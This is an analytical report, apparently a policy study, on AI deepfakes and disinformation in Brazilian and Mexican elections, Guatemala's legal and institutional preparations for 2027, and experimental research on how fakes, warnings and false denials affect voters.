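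The worst trouble came after the runoff on 25 October and had little to do with AI. On the afternoon of the vote, a Supreme Court judge extended voting by two hours nationwide because of public transport problems. Lula won, but Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled (PBS News, *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results*, 2026).

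The extension was legally disputed. Electoral prosecutors had opposed it, and some lawyers told the BBC that the judge had no legal basis for it. The court had also begun publishing partial results at the original closing time, while some people could still vote. But Capoccia reports that Bolsonaro's own team had asked for longer voting hours because of heavy rain, that his party accepted defeat, and that judges on both courts ruled out an annulment.

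False claims then enlarged the dispute. A supposed expert report on social media attributed 1.8 million votes to the extra hours. In *Relatório aponta fraude nas eleições, mas distorce dados do TSE*, Girotto (2026) pointed out that official data showed 34,393 records after 5 p.m. The invented figure was more than 50 times too high. Girotto does not mention AI, and the false report could easily have been made without it.

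Events in Brazil during the month before Mirador Electoral's launch therefore give some support to Marroquín's remark that people there had misused AI to deceive voters. The misuse is well documented, but its effect is uncertain because counts of posts and lawsuits do not measure how many people believed a fake or changed their vote. The effect of the court's rules is equally uncertain, because Brazil had no comparable election without them and the amount of AI content rose while the tools were improving and the stakes were higher than in 2024.

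### How far Guatemala resembles these countries

In both Mexico and Brazil, people mostly used AI fakes for familiar kinds of deception: investment scams, invented endorsements, bogus polls, stolen news brands and sexual humiliation. The hardest cases to resolve were audio recordings that experts could not prove real or fake. Officials could order content removed, but some disputes continued after the election. Mexico and Brazil are the region's two most populous countries, with large national newsrooms and many researchers watching their campaigns. Their experience cannot show how much AI fakes mattered in Honduras, Costa Rica, Peru or Colombia, which also voted in 2025 and 2026. Two of those countries are closer to Guatemala in size.

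Guatemala's campaigns use much the same platforms, including WhatsApp. Brazil's exemption for private messages suggests that even detailed rules would leave much of what circulates on WhatsApp unregulated. The Tijuana recording is probably a better guide to what might happen in Guatemala's municipal races than the videos of Mexico's presidential candidates.

Guatemala has less capacity than Brazil to respond to AI fakes. In Brazil, a fact-checking organisation kept a running count of AI posts, and a court judged individual videos during the campaign. In Guatemala, the alliance La Linterna had limited reach in 2023.

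Brazil's electoral court wrote rules on AI for the 2024 vote and revised them for 2026, while Guatemala last thoroughly reformed its electoral law in 2016, before today's image and voice generators existed. Copying Brazil's rules would carry a risk, because ordering removals and shifting the burden of proof require voters and parties to accept the body that decides, and most Guatemalans have little or no trust in their electoral tribunal. If the tribunal took down a candidate's video, the candidate could present the order as further evidence of bias.

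Indigenous voters may need particular attention. Becker Castellaro and colleagues describe how racist disinformation in Bolivia attacked Indigenous people's right to take part in politics, and warn that AI could make such campaigns cheaper and more personal. They do not document any election in which AI was used this way. But Indigenous organisations led many of the protests that defended Guatemala's 2023 result, which makes them a likely target if someone disputes the 2027 result.

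Independent copies of the tally sheets helped rebut fraud claims in Guatemala in 2023, and such copies are a useful protection against a repeat of Brazil's dispute over the count. Faked recordings of a candidate's private remarks would be harder to rebut because nobody keeps a similar record of what candidates say in private.

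## Guatemala's rules and preparations during 2026

Guatemala's rules on campaign advertising mainly cover traditional media. Before 2016, parties bought advertising from media companies and told the tribunal what they had spent. Under the 2016 reform of the electoral law, the tribunal buys the space and divides it among the parties. Erazo and Texaj explain that the reform was meant to give parties more equal access to voters and remove an opportunity for corruption. The scheme covers television, radio, print and billboards, but the reform did not mention social networks.

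The tribunal had some freedom to fill that gap. Article 63 of the regulations under the law defines the media broadly so that the rules cover all of them. For the 2023 election, however, the magistrates interpreted the rules as excluding social networks. Parties could advertise freely on Facebook or TikTok if they reported the purchases and stayed within the overall spending limit. Because this was an interpretation, new magistrates could change it without waiting for Congress.

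Bringing social networks into the scheme would probably do little about deepfakes, though, because the scheme deals with paid advertising space. The tribunal pays only about 20% of the usual commercial rate, and few of the large media groups have signed up, so a foreign platform would have little reason to join. The scheme also gives half of the space to presidential candidates, a quarter to congressional candidates and a quarter to mayoral candidates, a formula that makes no sense for a video that a supporter posts for free.

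### What the law can do about a deepfake

The existing rules can apply indirectly to some AI-made content, depending on who publishes it and when. A party that pays to promote a deepfake has to report the purchase like any other advertisement, but it does not have to show that the video is genuine. Erazo and Texaj, drawing on a 2019 report by CICIG, a UN-backed commission that investigated corruption in Guatemala, note that the tribunal's financial auditors lack the independence and resources to check party accounts properly. Money that parties spend on recruiting supporters also does not count toward the campaign spending limit.

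Guatemala's electoral law bans campaigning outside the official period. Under article 94 bis, a person who campaigns too early can lose the right to register as a candidate, and in 2023 the authorities used this rule to keep the presidential hopeful Roberto Arzú out of the race. The penalty does not threaten people who are not seeking office, such as the operator of an anonymous Facebook page. A forger could also use the rule against a rival by publishing a fake early advertisement that appears to come from the rival's campaign.

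Ordinary criminal law may also apply. Guatemala's penal code punishes calumny, insult and defamation, so a candidate could file a complaint over a fake video of them taking a bribe. But the candidate would first need to find out who made or published it, and the case could easily outlast the campaign. Guatemala also has no data protection law that would let a victim object to the use of their face or voice.

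Women targeted by sexual deepfakes have few ways to get help. Guatemala has no separate crime of online violence against women. The interior ministry has a telephone line for victims, but its staff can offer only technical and safety advice on online political violence. In 2023 the tribunal adopted a protocol on violence against women in politics, which covers candidates, officials, party members and voters. The protocol directs victims to other institutions and does not list the tribunal as a place to file a complaint. Elena Motta, an independent member of Congress, told Erazo and Texaj that the tribunal neither applies the protocol nor does enough to publicize it.

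Congress was working on two relevant bills in 2025:

- **Initiative 6347** would create a cybersecurity law that defines crimes committed online.
- **A bill on political violence against women** was at an early drafting stage in the women's committee, with technical support from UN Women and the Netherlands Institute for Multiparty Democracy. The draft covered only women who already held elected office, so it would not have helped a first-time candidate.

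Neither bill had enough support to pass when Erazo and Texaj wrote their study, and it is unclear how far either had advanced by December 2026. Electoral reform was also under discussion. The Tribunal Supremo Electoral made campaign finance and the rules for campaign media one of the main themes of its 2024 document on reforming the electoral law.

### The cases on early campaigning

New magistrates took over the tribunal in 2026 and soon faced a steady flow of cases about early campaigning. Prensa Libre reported 140 open files by 25 June. The number rose to 150 a month later and to 195 by 25 August, according to Canal Antigua's *Suman 195 expedientes por posible campaña anticipada* (2026). It then levelled off, and Prensa Libre counted 196 in early September.

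*Más de 140 expedientes por presunta campaña anticipada* (Díaz, 2026) reports that most of the files open in June came from citizens' complaints. Others came from the tribunal's own media monitoring. The tribunal examines each complaint for signs of an offence and can refer the case to other authorities.

The cases moved slowly. In late August the magistrate Quelvin Jiménez said they were still at the administrative stage, where the tribunal's inspectors collect evidence and let the accused respond. In about 30 cases, the tribunal had not yet notified the people involved. These steps protect a politician who has done nothing wrong, including one who says a video is fake, but they would be far too slow for a deepfake that appears two days before the vote.

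Prensa Libre reported that 95% of the files, or about 186 of the 196, involve social media. In July, officials had said that the cases centred on events presented as social or community activities, according to Canal Antigua's *TSE mantiene abiertos 150 expedientes por supuesta campaña anticipada* (2026). Both descriptions can be accurate, because a politician who hands out gifts at a village festival usually posts the pictures online.

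The numbers show that the tribunal is willing to act on social media posts even though it left social networks out of the advertising scheme in 2023. They don't measure how much of this material was false or made with AI. The rule on early campaigning can prohibit a truthful video but may not cover a deepfake that attacks a politician without promoting anyone.

The tribunal also warned that early campaigners might not be able to register as candidates. The warning may restrain politicians who plan to stand, but critics will watch closely how the magistrates apply it. In 2023, MOE-Gt found that some refusals to register candidates relied on discretionary and ambiguous readings of the rules. The tribunal would invite the same criticism if it barred one candidate over a Facebook video but let another with similar videos stand.

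### The tribunal's plans against disinformation

The tribunal announced an observatory on disinformation in June, when it reported the first 140 files. An observatory can collect false posts, look for patterns and publish corrections. It would need a separate legal power to make platforms delete posts, and the advertising scheme is a doubtful basis for that power because the tribunal has interpreted the scheme as excluding social networks. It is unclear whether the observatory was operating by early December.

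The tribunal already has a unit for some of this work, the Unidad Especializada sobre Medios de Comunicación y Estudios de Opinión, which the 2016 reform created. It runs the software that parties use to book their free advertising, monitors the media, and handles the rules on opinion polls. Its role in polling rules could be useful in 2027 because fake polls circulated in 2023. But neither the law nor the regulations clearly define the unit's powers, and Erazo and Texaj report that its criteria have therefore changed depending on who was in charge.

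Prensa Libre's *Decisión Libre* (2026) reports that by July, that person was Pablo Portocarrero. It says the unit's task was to find early campaigning and political attacks, and that the tribunal was seeking help from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in controlling social networks during the campaign.

Meta's cooperation would be valuable because the company can see who runs a page and who pays for its advertisements, even on anonymous pages like those that ran smears in 2023. Meta can also remove a fake from its platforms much faster than a court can identify its author. But an agreement with Meta would not cover TikTok or X, and it would do little about private WhatsApp messages. A voluntary agreement also would not give the tribunal the power to order removals, which Brazil's electoral court has. It is unclear whether Meta accepted the approach.

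In late August the tribunal said it would launch a mobile app in September for reporting early campaigning, according to Prensa Libre's *TSE lanzará en septiembre una app para denunciar campaña electoral anticipada* (2026). The launch is unconfirmed. An app would make it easier for citizens to file complaints, already the main source of cases. But a net center could also more easily flood the tribunal with complaints against one candidate, so the number of complaints would be a poor guide to who is breaking the rules.

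The app would also receive more reports from some parts of the country than others. In the 2018 census, 71% of people in urban areas had access to a mobile phone, compared with 51% in rural areas. The figure was 69% among Ladinos, who are mostly of mixed descent, and 52% among Maya people. Access has probably grown since then, but a fake about a mayor in a rural Maya municipality may still be among the least likely to be reported to the tribunal.

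In August the tribunal also proposed a new system for publishing provisional results, which Canal Antigua calls the Sistema de Información Preliminar. It has seven steps, and volunteers will still count the votes by hand at each polling station. The new name might help voters understand that the first figures are not final, which caused much confusion in 2023. But the tribunal would have to explain an unfamiliar system to people who already distrust its technology. Publishing the contracts and security audits, which it did not do last time, would be a good start.

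In October, the tribunal took broader measures, training the political parties and setting up a board to coordinate election security. The board brings several institutions together to prevent and respond to risks during the election, according to Prensa Libre's *TSE presenta mesa interinstitucional para coordinar la seguridad de las elecciones* (2026). Training can help a party avoid breaking the rules by accident, but it will not have much effect on a party that spreads a false claim deliberately or on anonymous networks that answer to no party.

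In November the tribunal launched a second board, the Mesa Nacional de Prevención de la Conflictividad Electoral, to spot and calm political tensions around the country before they turn violent. This board was already under way when the magistrate Alexander Velásquez discussed it on the radio on 10 November. *TSE promueve acciones para prevenir la violencia y combatir la desinformación electoral* (Alvarez, 2026) reports his comments after the murder of the congressman Julio Portillo. Velásquez said that the tribunal could not call a killing electoral violence until prosecutors and the interior ministry had investigated, and he described the tribunal's role as preventive and educational. By the same logic, finding out who made a deepfake would probably be a job for prosecutors and the police.

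Velásquez also explained why disinformation belongs in a plan to prevent conflict. He called 2011 the most violent election year of Guatemala's democratic era, with attacks on candidates and killings during the campaign. In 2019 and 2023, conflict came mostly after the vote, when people distrusted the results and talked of fraud. A false claim about the count could therefore lead to protests even after a peaceful campaign.

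The tribunal plans to respond with a National Coalition against Disinformation, which Velásquez said it would present within days. The coalition is supposed to include parties, news media, civil society groups, universities and the education ministry. Members would spread accurate information and raise public awareness of the problem. A search in early December found no report that the coalition had launched.

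The coalition's membership may matter more than its formal powers, because voters who distrust the tribunal may still listen to a university, a local radio station or their own party. This only works if the members can check claims themselves and contradict the tribunal when it is wrong. The parties are the least reliable members, since UNE's account published an altered tally sheet despite their 2023 pact against disinformation.

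By December, the tribunal had announced many plans, most of which involve monitoring, teaching and coordinating. These could help it notice a deepfake sooner and respond publicly, but they don't settle who would decide whether a recording is fake, how quickly, or what would happen to the person who published it.

### The claim that AI smears had grown by 4,000%

In July 2026, the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre's *Expertos advierten alcances de la Inteligencia Artificial en la campaña política* reported experts' claim that smear campaigns made with AI had grown by 4,000% since 2022, which would mean 41 times as many. Searches found no study or dataset behind the figure, so readers cannot check which country it covers, what counted as a campaign or how AI involvement was determined.

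The starting year alone makes the number hard to interpret. Convincing image and voice generators were only beginning to reach the general public in 2022, so almost any count from that year will start close to zero. A rise from two campaigns to 82 and a rise from 200 to 8,200 are both increases of 4,000%, but they would be very different problems.

The number would be particularly hard to establish for Guatemala. Observers of the 2023 election described no specific AI fake, so it isn't clear what could serve as an earlier baseline. In Chequeado's *El uso de la inteligencia artificial en las desinformaciones del 2024* (2025), fact-checkers from nine Latin American countries, including Guatemala, studied the disinformation they had found in 2024 and acknowledged that the region still had no clear picture of how much AI contributed.

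Growth in AI-made smears is still plausible. Lupa's count for Brazil also rose steeply, and it comes from a named organisation that examined individual items. The Guatemalan figure has no such support, so it is not reliable as a measurement unless its source is found.

A count of cases would be more useful than a percentage. The number of deepfakes of Guatemalan politicians that circulated in 2025 and 2026 is unknown, because the tribunal's figures on early campaigning do not separate deepfakes from other posts. If the new observatory published each fake it found, with the date, platform and evidence, Guatemala would at least have a baseline when the campaign begins.

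### What International IDEA recommends

The study by Erazo and Texaj, which International IDEA published in August 2026, is the most detailed assessment of how prepared Guatemala is. They reviewed laws and earlier research, interviewed ten people involved in elections and held a focus group with six women who had political or institutional experience. Several interviews took place in September 2025, before the new magistrates took over, so they reveal more about the problems those magistrates inherited than about the magistrates' own work.

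Erazo and Texaj think AI makes political systems more vulnerable because it can produce highly realistic false content, and that Guatemala's institutions cannot yet respond quickly enough. Blanca Alfaro, a magistrate of the previous tribunal, told them the tribunal could not afford to deal with disinformation alone and needed the state's help with computer security. Marielos Fuentes, of the civic group Guatemala Visible, said people could reduce the impact of disinformation but could not stop its techniques from improving. She wanted people to learn to recognise disinformation campaigns, much as Acción Ciudadana now advises.

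Erazo and Texaj want any national AI strategy or law to deal explicitly with deepfakes and other abuse that falls disproportionately on women in politics. Their discussion of deepfakes of women relies mainly on research from other countries. Their evidence from Guatemala concerns insults, threats and harassment, mostly without AI. It is reasonable to expect sexual deepfakes from this evidence, but it does not show how common they already are.

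Their recommendations also include:

- a full reform of the electoral law, after a national discussion led by the tribunal
- clear criteria on early campaigning and the use of social networks
- monitoring of social networks, together with journalists and news organisations
- agreements with digital platforms and the media on information campaigns
- a network of media and specialist organisations that can check false stories quickly during the campaign
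- teaching the public to identify election disinformation
- records of online violence against women politicians, and better support for victims

The tribunal's observatory, its approach to Meta and the planned coalition broadly match the items on monitoring and cooperation. A full reform of the law is much harder to achieve in time, because the tribunal is due to call the election in January 2027 and changing the rules after that would invite complaints that Congress was favouring somebody. The clear criteria are more urgent and easier to deliver. The tribunal can publish them without a new law, and candidates need them now because they could lose their place on the ballot over a social media post.

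Erazo and Texaj also suggest that the tribunal could use AI, starting with administrative work such as planning election-day resources, checking party memberships and looking for irregularities in campaign spending, with human supervision and audits. This is sensible, because a mistake in a spending check can be corrected in private, while one near the vote count would feed new claims of fraud. One of their interviewees, Víctor Valenzuela, who chaired Congress's electoral affairs committee, disagreed and thought AI could backfire because the tribunal was not ready for it.

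### The risk to journalists and critics

Rules against false content can also be used against journalists and critics, which is a serious objection given Guatemala's recent history. After the 2023 runoff, the public prosecutor's office asked the Constitutional Court to order state institutions to protect it from supposed attacks by journalists and influencers on social media. The court refused. Under a broad law against false content, prosecutors might not have needed to ask, because they could have opened criminal cases against the same people.

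Journalists were already under heavy pressure that year. UDEFEGUA, a Guatemalan group that protects human rights defenders, recorded 1,432 attacks on them. EU observers found that journalists in 12 of the country's 22 departments were censoring themselves after threats. The newspaper elPeriódico closed in 2023 after financial pressure and a criminal prosecution that affected its founder, José Rubén Zamora, and many of its journalists.

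In 2022, Congress passed a cybercrime law and then shelved it after press groups objected that the authorities could use it against their critics. The sponsors of initiative 6347 will have to show that their bill does not carry the same risk.

A law against deepfakes could also increase the liar's dividend. If publishing a deepfake were a crime, a politician could dismiss a genuine leaked recording as fake and demand an investigation of the journalist who released it. Even if the case failed, the journalist might have to hand over equipment or reveal a source, and other journalists might not publish similar recordings.

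However, leaving abuse unregulated can silence people too, and sexual deepfakes are a particularly harsh form of such abuse. Erazo and Texaj cite a 2022 study of women with a public voice in 15 countries of the region, including Guatemala. All the women interviewed said online violence had affected their part in public discussion. Eighty percent had limited their activity on social networks, and 40% had avoided writing or speaking about certain subjects.

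*Inteligência Artificial e Eleições* (2026), by the free-expression group ARTIGO 19, also concludes that regulating AI in elections is necessary but insufficient. It traces much of the danger to older problems in Latin American democracies, such as inequality, concentrated media ownership, weak institutions and the exclusion of some social groups. It calls for independent audits and a role for civil society, which would make it harder for one institution to use the rules for its own ends.

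The objection is therefore strongest against a general ban on false political content, because someone in power would have to decide what is true, and much weaker against narrow rules. A law against making or sharing sexual images of a real person without consent would not require a judge to assess political claims. A rule requiring parties to label realistic AI-made images, video and sound in their own advertising would apply to the people competing for power, not to journalists. Neither rule would stop an anonymous smear on WhatsApp. Congress would have to pass the first, but the parties could agree to the second before the campaign begins.

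## How much AI fakes affect votes and trust

Researchers disagree about how much harm deepfakes do, and whether rules on deepfakes are worth their risks depends partly on the answer. Some think a convincing fake can swing an election. Others think the fear is excessive, because people can already make "cheap fakes" with ordinary editing, actors or false captions, and because most voters are hard to persuade.

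### The debate before and after the 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum named false information as the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI was amplifying it. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) argue that voters cannot tell synthetic political videos from real ones and don't realize this, so a fake made with publicly available tools can influence them as much as genuine footage. The researchers expect the problem to grow as the tools improve.

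Many specialists are worried too. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated the threat from different kinds of AI-made content. Political deepfake video received the highest average score, but political audio scored too close to it to rank one above the other. These ratings measure the experts' concern and don't show how such content affects voters.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of political falsehoods. They checked that prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, using every case of AI use that WIRED magazine had collected from the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Those 39 included satire, chatbot errors and campaign material such as translated speeches. Four of the other 39 were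 financial scams, leaving 35 deceptive political cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that a video editor or voice actor could have made a similar deceptive item without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the 2024 US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue that demand limits the effect of misinformation. People look for information that fits what they already believe, so a false story mostly reaches those who agree with it. AI makes such stories cheaper to produce, but the extra ones compete for the same people's attention. Making fakes more realistic also changes little, because a crude edit can satisfy people who want to believe it and even a perfect fake is unlikely to convert opponents. Kapoor and Narayanan add that people have raised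 similar alarms about new tools for over a century. A 1912 bill in the United States, for example, would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent.

This argument fits Guatemala less well than the United States. Kapoor and Narayanan say it may apply best to close, polarised races in which the leading parties can reach voters equally well. Arévalo's sudden rise before the 2023 first round suggests that many Guatemalans had no firm loyalties, so a late smear could sway them more easily.

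A few hundred dollars matters more in a small town than in a presidential campaign. In January 2024, a robocall using a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. The magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

Other researchers agree that most political deepfakes are not meant to fool anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* describes a Purdue University database in which most are satire, advocacy, education or attempts to make a candidate look good. But the deceptive minority may still have an effect. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue, told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed to stir up hostility between parties quite effectively and helped cement false impressions of candidates. He could be right even if Kapoor and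 Narayanan are right about the audience, because a fake that changes nobody's mind can still make a candidate's opponents angrier.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives another reason deceptive deepfakes have been scarce. Influencers and political consultants tend to use AI in obvious or flattering ways, because deception could damage their reputations or get them into legal trouble. If those risks are the main restraint, they will do little to stop Guatemala's net centers, whose operators hide their identities.

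The restraint may also be weakening among people who campaign openly. In March 2026, Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* described an advertisement from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which an AI-generated version of the Democratic candidate James Talarico spoke to the camera.

During Canada's 2025 election, most deepfakes came from accounts with little visibility and reached few people, according to *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025). Highly realistic invented images were rare but drew more engagement than most other political categories. A few deepfakes can therefore spread widely even when most do not.

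It is harder to tell whether any of this has changed a result. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) mentions a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake advertisement for his defeat. He may be right, but losing candidates have a reason to blame an unfair attack, and nobody can know how the vote would have gone without the advertisement.

### Whether fake video works better than fake text

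Experiments can isolate the effect of a fake by showing similar groups of people different versions of the same message. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger) reports an experiment of this kind, run in the United States in late 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. Each participant saw an imitation Facebook feed of real news. Some feeds also had an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate in that year's Democratic presidential primary, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, text or a skit by an impersonator. Other feeds had an ordinary attack advertisement or no false item.

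The deepfake video deceived 42% of those who saw it, compared with 44% for the audio and 42% for the false text, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video worsened people's feelings about Warren slightly more than the text or audio did, but the difference could easily have been chance. The video was also not significantly more damaging than the attack advertisement.

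Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reached a different result with 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. The results of *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, an Irish experiment with 443 people, fell between the two. A first-year student quickly made political deepfakes with simple online tools, and these planted false memories in some viewers. According to Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, the videos could also make people less willing to vote for a politician, but they did not consistently work better than text.

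The amount of detail may explain some of this disagreement. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) describes a foreign policy experiment in which an AI-generated video changed people's preferences about as much as a long plain text did, and both changed them more than a short text. A fake headline may therefore sway people less than a fake video, while a full written story may sway them just as much. The experiment did not involve a fake of a politician, so this is only a possible explanation.

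Fakes made without AI can also mislead people, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) presented 802 people with the same false message about a politician as a deepfake, a crude edit or a genuine video in a false context. Viewers did not find the deepfake or the crude edit very credible, but both still left them with a false belief. The deepfake also harmed their view of the politician. AI may therefore strengthen personal smears more than false factual claims.

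A fake can damage someone's reputation even when viewers doubt it is real. In 2021, Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the two videos they used. The American one made Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat, seem to sympathise with the people who stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seem to give an anti-immigrant speech.

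Participants found the fakes far less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. The drop was largest among the politicians' supporters, because opponents already rated them low. The videos did not change viewers' wider political beliefs, and the politicians' ratings had mostly recovered by the end of the week. Actors supplied the voices and the videos had small visual flaws, so a current fake might be more convincing.

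In a study of newer material, Amacher and colleagues asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented housing measure, showed them a real or AI-generated video for or against it, and then asked again. Real and AI-generated videos changed opinions by a similar amount.

This is weaker evidence of a threat than it may seem. The researchers measured how far each answer moved but ignored the direction, so a viewer put off by the video counted the same as one persuaded by it. They also had no group that watched nothing, so it is hard to know how much of the movement the videos caused. And the test used an unfamiliar policy, chosen to avoid strong feelings. The results suggest that an AI presenter can be as persuasive as a human one, but they do not show what happens when a fake shows a well-known candidate confessing to a crime.

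### What a warning label changes

Viewers may still let a video affect their judgement after a label tells them it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), which reports three experiments, two in the United States and one in the United Kingdom, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The first two used a video in which a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe.

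In the second experiment, some people saw a real recording of an actor playing Carter and others saw a version with a different face swapped in. Before the video, they received no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which background noise covered the confession. The table shows how many people judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason.

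| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Confession covered by noise | 10.4% | – | – |

The specific warning clearly helped, but almost half of the people who received it before the deepfake still relied on the confession. Some of them may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the people who received either warning and agreed that the video was fake. Nearly 45% of that group still used the video to conclude that Carter was guilty.

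The third experiment used newer technology and a different story, in which a vegan influencer seemed to admit eating meat. A specific warning reduced the share of participants who believed the fake confession from 87.5% to 56%.

The groups were small, with 34 to 60 people each in the last two experiments. The fictional setting is a bigger problem, because some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story, much as film viewers accept that a character committed a murder. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule this out.

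*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two larger British experiments, each with 1,250 people. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and all but a control group then watched a video of an AI-generated witness accusing a fictional local politician. A warning made viewers less likely to think the politician guilty, but they remained more suspicious of him than people who had not seen the video. Even combined with damaging information about the witness, such as past fraud convictions, the warning reduced the video's influence by only about half.

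Evidence on fact-checks is mixed. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm to reputations. In the experiment by Hameleers and his colleagues, fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos but did not restore people's opinions of the politicians.

### When politicians call genuine recordings fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults that tested whether politicians gain by falsely dismissing a true story. Each participant learned about one of four real scandals in which a former politician had made an embarrassing or insensitive remark. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or claimed the story was false. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

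When participants read about the scandal in text, the politician's claims that the story was false raised support for him by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychology researchers call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants opposed the politician when he stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when he claimed the story was false. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

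The results for video were much weaker. Only one of four tests showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents. That test took place in November 2022, just after an election, when more participants had heard of deepfakes than in the first experiment.

Politicians may also not need deepfakes as an excuse. In the remaining experiment, claiming that a story was false worked 0.10 standard deviations better than apologising, but not significantly better than a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues therefore could not show that politicians who lie today gain more from it than those who lied in the past.

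Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a larger gain from falsely calling genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany, most of them students, watched one of two American politicians slurring their words during a speech. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 on a scale from one to seven, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology.

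Some of that gap probably comes from the apology, which acknowledged the embarrassing video. The experiment had no group in which the politicians stayed silent, so it cannot show how much the deepfake claim itself helped. The participants were also unlikely to know these politicians or how they normally spoke.

Local knowledge can make a false denial harder to believe. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a Sudanese case in which a man named Ardol claimed on Twitter that a genuine recording was AI-made. Only 1.9% of the responses accepted the claim. Many people thought the recording had too many inside jokes and too much local jargon for AI to have produced it. But people who comment online are not a representative sample, and AI can now imitate more of that detail.

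The disputed recordings of Martí Batres in Mexico and André Fernandes in Brazil were audio. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues tested audio alone, so it is unclear how well a false denial works when a recording has no picture and experts cannot determine whether it is real.

### Trust in genuine news

Warnings about deepfakes can also make people doubt real recordings. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning did not make people more likely to call either video a deepfake. But when the recording was real, it lowered their average belief in Carter's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to +3. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using general warnings at all.

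If Acción Ciudadana only tells voters to beware of deepfakes, they could doubt a genuine recording of a mayor buying votes. It would be safer to name a particular fake and give the evidence against it. But a mistaken warning can also do harm. When viewers received a specific warning about the real video, a third did not rely on it, compared with about a tenth of those who received no warning.

Labels may also affect how people judge other content. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which people assumed that unlabelled posts were accurate because other posts carried a label. Other studies they review found lower trust in both true and false content. Participants in their own experiments saw only one deepfake, so the results cannot show how voters would respond to seeing labels every day for months.

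Party loyalty affects which videos people accept as real. Barari and colleagues also asked participants to judge authentic videos. Half of the Republicans but only 20% of the Democrats believed that a clip reflecting badly on President Barack Obama was real. For a clip of President Donald Trump urging caution over COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. People were already rejecting inconvenient real recordings in 2020, before good video generators were widely available.

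There is less evidence that a single false claim damages trust in the media generally. Schiff and colleagues found no such effect when they compared the politicians' false claims with silence. Grohmann and colleagues also found none, although participants who mistook the real video for a deepfake tended to trust the media less. The mistake may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrust the media may be quicker to call a video fake. Neither team tested repeated exposure, which voters would get during a campaign.

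### How far the results apply to Guatemala

None of these experiments took place in Central America. Those with a known location were in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany. Hameleers and his colleagues found very similar reactions among Americans and the Dutch despite their different party systems, so some of the psychology may apply elsewhere. It is much less certain that the effects would be the same size.

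Several differences could make Guatemalan voters easier to influence. Their party loyalties appear weaker, and they may receive a recording from a relative on WhatsApp, whom they trust more than an anonymous account. Language could matter too. In Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, British participants found the fake witness more believable with an Indian accent than with a British one, possibly because they noticed flaws more easily in familiar speech. If so, someone who grew up speaking a Mayan language might find a fake in Spanish harder to judge.

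Other differences could make fakes less effective in Guatemala. Guatemalans who already distrust politicians may not think much worse of a candidate after one more scandal. In a small municipality, people may know a mayor well enough to notice that a recording sounds wrong.

### When a small effect can still matter

Most of these experiments suggest that one fake will not change many votes, but a few votes may be enough to change the result of a local race. Suppose 6,000 people vote for mayor in a municipality, and the leading candidate is ahead of a single rival by 3,060 votes to 2,940. A fake reaches half of the leader's supporters, or 1,530 people, and persuades 4% of them to switch to the rival. Those 61 voters are about 1% of the total, but the rival now wins by 3,001 votes to 2,999. In the 2023 presidential runoff, a fake would have had to switch more than 437,000 votes to change the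 result.

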